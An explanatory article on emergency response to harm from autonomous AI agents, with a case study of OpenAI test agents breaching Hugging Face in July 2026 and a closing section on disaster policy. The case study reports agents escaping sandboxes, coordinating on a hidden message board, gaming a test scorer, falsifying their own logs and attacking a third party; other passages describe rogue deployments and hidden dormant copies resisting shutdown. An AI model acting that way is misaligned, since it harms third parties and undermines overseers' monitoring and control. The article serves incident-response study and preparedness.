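# Responding to widespread harm from autonomous AI agents: containment, coordination and preparedness

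## Widespread harm from AI agents and the stages of an emergency

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or using accounts, with little or no human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, carry out research and serve customers. When an agent does damage, the firm running it can usually stop it and repair the damage. Emergency planning for AI agents covers cases where that is not enough, either because the agents are running in many places at once or because so many payments, hospitals or power stations depend on them that stopping them would also cause damage.

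Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* imagined machines taking control in 1872, and Alan Turing cited it when he wrote about the same possibility. Planning how to respond is much more recent. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that most work directly on the subject appeared within a year of his own, and that AI safety research has focused almost entirely on prevention.

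### What an agent is and what keeps it running

An AI agent is built around a model, which by itself only turns an input into an output. Developers surround the model with software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer to type commands into. The model proposes a step, and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. This loop repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

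Agents' ability to operate autonomously for long periods has changed quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, used evidence up to December 2025. It described agents that lost track of long tasks and could not sustain the autonomous operation that the worst scenarios require. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures refer to how long the human would take, not how long the agent runs. Models still do worse on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable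 answer.

An agent needs four things to keep going:

- **Computing power.** The most capable models run on specialised chips, mostly in data centres, and the chips need electricity.
- **Network access.** Many agents run on a customer's machine but send every step to a model on someone else's servers. Without a connection such an agent stops.
- **Credentials.** Passwords and digital keys open the accounts and systems in which an agent works.
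- **Money.** Somebody pays for the computing. An agent cut off from its paying customer would need another source.

Each of the four is also a point where someone can intervene. Gruetzemacher gives a longer list for a system operating worldwide, adding factories and robots to data centres, networks and power. Factories and robots matter mainly for a system that must maintain its own hardware without human help. He thinks some items on the list could be enough on their own for a system to survive in one place, so cutting off one of them may not end an incident.

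The damage an agent can do depends on what its owner has connected it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes access (the channels through which a system can affect the world) from permissions (what its owner has authorised it to do). An agent that manages cloud servers has a great deal of both, including the means to start new machines, whereas a customer service chatbot has little of either.

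An AI model is a file, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies at once as the available chips allow, each with the full skill of the original. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were in contact with one another during the July 2026 events that included a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Copies also share their faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on one model may fail in the same way at the same time, though it found little evidence of this yet in systems in use. If a model exists only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop running it for everyone. No one can do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it themselves.

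METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It judged that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies gave METR unusual access, but each could redact its own information and could have withdrawn silently before publication.

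### What "loss of control" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". It focuses on active loss of control, in which systems undermine human oversight, and sets aside passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their control weakens. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first.

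Other definitions of loss of control are wider. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, includes any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

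Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives up on a single threshold. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works, drew 12 concrete scenarios from them and compared these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It arrived at three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for events of national importance.
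- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Suppose an agent wipes the patient records of several hospitals and its developer switches it off within the hour. Under RAND's wording, this could well be a loss of control, since oversight failed and the results might be catastrophic. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it is not, because the developer regained control easily. Apollo would first ask how much damage was done. The disagreement matters in practice because legislation and company safety policies already use the term "loss of control". Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which such an incident should set off an emergency response. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept of loss of control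 "poorly defined to date".

The hospital case also shows that widespread harm does not require loss of control in the strict sense. The developer regained control in an hour, but the records were still gone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that people can lose control of their affairs through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining that control.

### Kinds of incident and degrees of severity

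Gruetzemacher adopts the strict definition and separates its two cases, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. When it is extremely costly, responders need a plan for containment, removal and recovery. When it is impossible, no such plan helps, and the only useful work is to find and close beforehand the routes by which a system could reach that position. "Impossible" here covers any lasting state of affairs that people can no longer reverse, including those short of extinction.

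He then divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an accidental incident, systems cause harm without working against anyone. Trading agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, or separate systems might compete for electricity or funds until they use up the supply. In an adversarial incident, a system works against the people trying to control it, for example by resisting shutdown or hiding copies of itself.

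The right response depends on the cause. An accidental incident tends to stop once someone breaks the link between the interacting systems, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic halts that operators can reset quickly. For a system that adapts to each countermeasure, he recommends an escalation ladder, which is a planned series of increasingly harsh steps. Responders keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

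The division is not always clear. Gruetzemacher classifies what he calls slow capture as accidental. In slow capture, institutions come to depend on AI over years and their staff forget how to manage without it. It is hard to see which limit would trigger an automatic halt in such a case. He also concedes that he has not worked out how responders would recognise which type of incident they face, and they may have to act in the first hours without knowing.

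A separate scale measures severity by the response an incident justifies. The examples here are invented.

*Class 0* incidents do not justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, and measures against them affect at most a single facility. For example, a retailer's purchasing agents, all running in one data centre, might start placing and cancelling orders with each other's suppliers over a weekend. The data centre would halt the job on Sunday night, and the retailer would spend a month sorting out invoices.

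*Class 1* incidents justify shutting down groups of servers or whole cloud regions, cutting off parts of a network, and disabling robots. For example, agents that no customer is directing might appear at several cloud companies in three countries and disrupt payroll systems. Whenever one company closed their accounts, copies elsewhere would keep running. Governments might then order the affected regions taken offline for two days, and thousands of uninvolved businesses would lose their websites and booking systems.

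*Class 2* incidents justify a wide-scale emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. For example, agents embedded in ports, telecommunications and electricity control across a continent might resist every attempt to remove them and begin locking out human operators. Officials would then cut electricity to whole regions, knowing that people who depend on medical equipment may die.

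Gruetzemacher intends each class to differ from the next by roughly an order of magnitude and admits that the boundaries are grey. This scale is in some tension with the strict definition, because Class 0 includes events that a developer can end with trivial effort, which are hardly "extremely costly" to bring under control. He would move up a class when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the stronger measure would cause. Officials who counted only the damage already done would act late against agents that multiply. It would be more sensible to count the harm they expect if they don't use the stronger measure, although that is much harder to estimate.

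### The stages of response and who acts

Computer security already has a standard form of incident management, the organised handling of such events. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) long taught a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, explains that this cycle suited a time when incidents were rare and recovery took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the guidance advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they learn them instead of waiting until recovery ends.

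The third phase combines several tasks, and for agents it helps to separate containment from removal. Containment stops agents from spreading or doing further harm. Removal, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization, makes sure that no working copy or access route remains. If responders lift containment before removal is complete, the remaining agents can spread and do harm again.

No standard yet fixes who does what when the cause is an AI agent. Combining NIST's guidance with the proposals of Somani and colleagues and of Gruetzemacher gives roughly this division of labour:

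| Stage | AI developer | Cloud provider | Infrastructure operator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writes and rehearses escalation procedures | Agrees in contracts what it may switch off | Plans to run essential services without AI | Sets definitions and reporting channels |
| Detection | Monitors its models and agents | Compares events across customers | Reports unexplained faults | Collects reports and warns others |
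| Containment | Stops the model and withdraws credentials | Suspends accounts or shuts down servers | Disconnects affected systems | Authorises measures that disrupt whole regions or sectors |
| Removal | Helps identify copies of its model | Searches its machines for them | Rebuilds compromised equipment | Coordinates across companies and borders |
| Recovery | Restarts systems in a restricted mode | Brings customers back in stages | Restores the most essential services first | Sets priorities and informs the public |
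| Review | Corrects the failure | Shares what it found | Revises its plans | Changes rules where they fell short |

A cloud provider may see trouble before anyone else because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, a service provider can connect events at many customers that each look minor alone. They also caution that providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, so responders must allow for the provider itself being compromised.

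More disruptive measures need approval from more senior people. In an ordinary company incident, specialist staff confirm what has happened and limit the damage, but senior leaders may have to approve shutting down a critical service. A Class 2 measure would need authorisation at the highest political level and near certainty that the threat is real. Gruetzemacher doubts that officials could become that certain quickly.

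### How an agent incident compares with other emergencies

**Cyberattacks** are the emergencies most similar to widespread harm from AI agents. Both can involve stolen credentials, damaged data and intruders that are hard to find, and responders would use much of the same equipment and staff for either. In most cyberattacks, though, people direct the tools. They need sleep, can fear arrest, and lose control of the attack if defenders cut their connection to it. An agent makes its own decisions, so it can continue without that connection. Self-spreading programs have long been able to run without a human operator, and the Morris worm of 1988 reached thousands of computers within a day. But the worm's instructions were fixed, so a remedy that worked on one copy worked on the rest, whereas an agent can change its approach when blocked. An agent may also be using access that its owner gave it,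 so that nothing looks like a break-in. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential for containing a loss of control but possibly insufficient, and they warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

An accidental incident has more in common with a **power cut**. One failure on an electricity grid can overload neighbouring equipment and spread faster than engineers can react, so grids disconnect parts of themselves automatically. In both emergencies, water, food distribution and medical care may be disrupted long after the original fault. But AI agents may resist attempts to stop them, which a grid fault does not. And although a blackout is usually the disaster itself, a government could choose to cause one to stop the gravest agent incidents.

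An agent incident resembles an **epidemic** in that both grow by copying. In both, early action takes less effort and prevents more harm than late action, some carriers show no symptoms, and a second wave can follow when restrictions end. Unlike doctors, responders to an agent incident can switch off the host. But software can spread in minutes, and an agent can react to news about the response, which a virus cannot do. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical system that leaves dormant copies on household devices, set to restart when news reports indicate that governments are relaxing their measures.

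## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and how it was handled

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another week to find out that the agents were its own. Both companies have published dated accounts, from which readers can work out how long each stage of the response took.

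The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and left off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to see the full extent of what the models could do. One of the two models behind the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

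Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Agents that could not solve a task as intended looked for ways to cheat.

### Six weeks of warning signs

The agents were supposed to work separately. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared internal service, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

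On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

Late on July 4, the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. While restoring it on July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and that afternoon they had a new message board.

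OpenAI saw models escape in late May, but it dates the decision not to stop a run to June 27, a date that also appears in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) merges these two events, reporting that OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run.

Besides affecting the size of the eventual attack, the delay left the message board open while OpenAI trained a new model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of this training to June 11. It reports that the "highly persistent" model had access to the shared service and to messages that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI also describes the research model that led the attack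 as highly persistent, and confirms that it trained while the board was in use. If OpenAI had closed the board when its team first saw it, the new model's training would still have been about two weeks away.

### How Hugging Face contained an attack from an unknown source

The attack's start date depends on whether one counts the preparation. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. The agents spent the first two days mostly preparing. They collected credentials that other people had leaked online, and they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base.

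The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's own servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, and were running commands there that afternoon. This is why the AI Incident Database dates the incident to July 11, and why Hugging Face says the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, although the whole campaign lasted more than four. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions took place that Saturday. Within 13 hours of running their first commands, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also copied private code and some private data.

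Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and they helped it notice a pattern across several alerts that revealed the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the attackers' entry route, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. When it published the disclosure on July 16, it could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know which model was involved or who was running it.

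The company therefore did not need attribution (knowing which system and operator were behind the attack) to protect itself. But without it, the company could not ask the operator to stop the agents. From July 13 to July 19, agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

It is also unclear how much Hugging Face did to end the attack. Greenblatt found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and that traffic on the message board fell sharply towards the end of July 13. The agents might have stopped soon anyway. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face's own disclosure says only that it detected the attack "earlier this week", so the primary accounts do not establish how long containment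 took.

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events from the attack, and it first tried leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. This also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

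Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet an open-weight model before they need one, but stresses that it does not object to safety filters as such. No company could stop Hugging Face from using an open-weight model, because nobody can switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams access to its models for defensive work.

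### How OpenAI found that the agents were its own

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer who wanted to know whether the breach had affected its data. (Willison puts this on July 16. The later and more detailed technical report gives the 17th.)

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, nearly six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the shared service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between the alert and then, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created another administrator account for themselves.

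Early on July 20, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards. The files they preserved included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted the company again to have them cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also come across the address of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's investigators had found the agents using, so the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

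OpenAI (2026) made this public on July 21 and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but the connection with Hugging Face emerged only because OpenAI called about the credentials and the two companies compared evidence. A less careful developer, or one that preferred not to know, might have cleaned up its own systems and left Hugging Face looking for an unknown attacker.

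The two companies' accounts give the following delays:

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting by OpenAI staff to first investigation by responders | About May 26 to June 27 | About 32 days |
| First sighting to formal security incident | About May 26 to July 5 | About 40 days |
| First recorded action of the attack to attribution | July 9 to July 20 | 11 days |
| First access to Hugging Face's servers to attribution | July 11 to July 20 | 9 days |
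| Hugging Face's disclosure to attribution | July 16 to July 20 | 4 days |
| OpenAI's last alert to first steps to stop the runs | July 19, 12:03 to 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Press figures are mostly compatible with these. The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline run from July 11 to the public announcement on July 21, a day after OpenAI told Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also counts to the announcement, so it gives five days from disclosure to attribution.

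Some of the reported details changed as the investigators learned more. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's first notice mentioned limited internal datasets and credentials. Its July 27 reconstruction added findings about customers' content, and later edits corrected the length of the campaign. A government or another company that acted on the first notice alone would have underestimated the breach.

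### Why the warnings did not lead to action

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had found it again on June 27. The people who decided to restart the evaluations therefore lacked information that colleagues had held for at least eight days.

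A likely reason is that staff treated the events as ordinary security problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw even the Hugging Face attack this way. After an ordinary break-in, responders repair the server and shut the intruder out. The July 5 intruders were OpenAI's own test agents, and the day after the rebuilt service came online, the company resumed the kind of testing that had produced them.

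OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about how serious this failure was. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote in the summary it published the same day that they "should have" done so.

OpenAI also does not explain why the on-call staff thought on June 27 that the run could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. This gap makes it harder to learn from the case, because a misunderstood alert would call for better training, whereas staff who understood it but felt unable to interrupt a test would need more authority.

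*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the newspaper, the executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The emails make it harder to regard the monitoring gap as an oversight, but they concerned monitoring in general, so they do not contradict OpenAI's statement that particular signs failed to reach its incident leaders.

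That gap was in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and looks for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used it on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations, which it had considered less risky than other work. The evaluations were therefore monitored only by conventional security tools, which watch for suspicious traffic and logins. These tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place between July 7, when testing resumed, and July 19, and OpenAI records no alerts from the tools in that interval.

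### OpenAI's new rules and the 30-minute limit

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on July 20 and stopped all use of the research model on July 25. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It also described a new monitoring system, which applies to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

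OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that it is a false alarm.

Under the second limit, a severe alert leads to a pause unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. On June 27, before this rule existed, staff investigated an alert, found that it was real and let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the rule had applied on July 19, responders would have had to halt the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule might not have applied, however, because that day's alert came from a conventional security tool and OpenAI has described the rule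 in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors.

Compliance still depends on people. OpenAI "expects" its responders to pause, and it is still building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page. In severe cases, it eventually wants shutdown to happen without a human decision.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, which would give a company in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

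OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what the developer intended) to its existing incident plan. The procedure will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents, and the teams that must respond. It will also specify who may stop a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt every evaluation of a given type at once. Its responders did not have such tools in July.

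OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have detected the agents' activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI tested its monitors on records of an attack it had already studied, after using what it had learned to make them better at catching this sort of behaviour, so they may do less well against something new.

The method also relies on models writing down what they are really doing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in this way. The agents in this case were often frank. One wrote that the group was attacking a third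 party and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and then carried on.

Even if the claim is right, an earlier alert would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI had an alert on June 27, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but had no rule at the time requiring anyone to act on it.

### METR's investigation and the limits of the case

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Greenblatt and two METR colleagues found that the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents coordinated the work and assigned tasks to others. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had described the attack in its July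 announcement as a search for test solutions. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway, though OpenAI found a few that refused.

Some agents worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Even so, responders who rely on an agent's own record should check it against logs the agent cannot alter.

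The independent investigation was narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the review period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the whole period as July 7 to 13.) The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned reforms, so no outsider has published a check of the internal alerts and decisions described above, or of the claim about current monitoring.

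OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", an alarming event that stops short of the worst outcome and could prompt action against larger risks. The harm was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or services. The incident would probably belong in Class 0 on Gruetzemacher's scale, because nobody had to restrict critical infrastructure to end it. It does not show whether governments could authorise a regional shutdown in time, or whether hospitals could keep working through one.

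The agents were also easier to stop than those in the more severe scenarios. They pursued a narrow goal, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. Most importantly, the models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Even so, removing them took longer than the company first thought. By July 23 staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found another version still running.

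## Why public concern tends to follow visible damage

Preparing for widespread harm from AI agents takes money, staff and new legal powers, which governments can get most easily just after something has gone badly wrong. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was alarming but did limited harm, so it will help show whether a near miss can prompt preparation as a disaster does. Research on floods, earthquakes and dangerous medicines gives some idea of what to expect.

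### Memory, attention and policy windows

In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described **availability**, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. But it leads people to underestimate dangers that have not yet produced any examples and to overestimate those that were recently in the news. Agents have never spread through cloud companies in three countries and resisted removal, so nobody can remember such an event the way most people can remember a power cut. A lack of public worry about it is therefore poor evidence that the risk is small.

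Public concern also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an **issue-attention cycle**, using pollution as his main example. At first experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that the problem can be fixed quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and attention moves to a newer issue. Downs expected this pattern when most people do not suffer from the problem themselves and many benefit from its causes. Harm from AI agents currently meets both conditions. Downs thought some effects would last, though, because the agencies and programmes that governments create during the alarm often outlive it.

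In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described how officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood shifts, each more or less independently. Occasionally all three line up and open a **policy window**, during which a proposal that has waited for years can suddenly pass. Windows close quickly, and few people can draft a good law from nothing in that time, so officials tend to use what specialists already have, even proposals written for a different problem.

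A disaster can create an opportunity to change policy. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, calls this a **focusing event**. It is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland found that its effect depends heavily on who is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers had organised for years to promote earthquake safety, and each new earthquake gave them an audience. No comparable group promoted hurricane safety, and debate in Congress after a hurricane dealt mostly with relief.

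### Flood insurance and disaster spending

A jump in US flood insurance sales is a reasonable sign that homeowners have become more worried about floods, because the government sets the price and does not raise it for homes that have flooded. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked sales across the country over 18 years and 643 large regional floods. In flooded communities, the share of homeowners with insurance rose to a peak 9% above its usual level, then declined steadily until, after nine years, he could no longer detect any effect. When a community flooded again, the same rise and fall followed.

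Homeowners had little statistical reason to react so strongly. Most communities have decades of flood records and detailed public maps, so one more flood adds hardly any information. News coverage probably played a part. Local television stations ran three times as many flood stories when a large flood hit their area, and homeowners in unflooded towns that received the same stations also bought more insurance. The increase there was a third as large as in the flooded towns, and it did not depend on distance from the flood or on whether the two places had similar flood histories.

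Gallagher found that the pattern in insurance sales could not come from homeowners sensibly calculating their risk from 50 years of floods. A model in which people give recent floods extra weight fits much better. Availability could also explain the pattern, but so could people moving house. Sales returned to normal faster in growing communities, which may be partly because newcomers never saw the flood. Federal rules may add to the initial jump, since households that accept disaster aid must keep flood insurance, but they cannot explain the purchases in towns that stayed dry.

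The effect does not always fade. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied the increase in insurance after Hurricane Sandy struck the New York area in 2012. The increase vanished after three years inside the official flood zone but lasted just outside it, where buying insurance is entirely voluntary. One plausible reason is that people inside the zone already knew they lived in a risky place, while those just outside learned this from the storm. If so, an AI incident that exposes a danger people had never considered could change behaviour for longer than one that confirms an old warning.

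Elected officials also have to consider what voters reward. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in nearly every US county. They looked at changes within each county and removed nationwide swings. They also controlled for the previous vote, because presidents send more relief to counties that already support them. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose. In their main estimate, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person is worth about 0.77 percentage points.

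"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not, to any detectable degree, spending on preparedness. The estimate for preparedness is precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief. Yet Healy and Malhotra calculate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over the longer term. These are averages, and they caution that the next project funded would probably do less. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness.

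Voters' short-sightedness, the explanation in the paper's title, does not seem to fully explain this pattern. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within a single presidential term. They also did not reward relief spending on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a government to prepare for AI incidents, because the money would go to rehearsals, backup systems and trained staff rather than directly to voters.

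Voters may care about preparedness more than election results suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded in 2022 that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. People may favour it when asked and still not choose a president on that basis. Americans in fire-prone parts of northern California or on hurricane coasts are no more willing than others to back spending on preparedness, so exposure to danger does not seem to increase support.

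### Disasters that changed the rules, and one that changed little

American drug law shows why it helps to have a proposal ready before a disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the product for safety. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stalled in Congress since 1933, and in 1938 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe.

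The thalidomide disaster led to another law. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere had prescribed the drug to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, but by the summer of 1962 his bill had lost much of its force. In July the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal, and by October President Kennedy had signed a strengthened bill into law.

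The best-known requirement of the 1962 US drug amendments was that manufacturers prove that their drugs work. But thalidomide was unsafe, and the 1938 law already covered safety. The disaster led Congress to pass a proposal that had been written for other reasons, much as Kingdon would have expected. The case also shows that a country can act on damage that happened mostly elsewhere, if the story is vivid and people can easily imagine themselves as the victims.

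Engineers can learn from disasters without waiting for a legislature. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), discusses the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. They redesigned the craft, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded.

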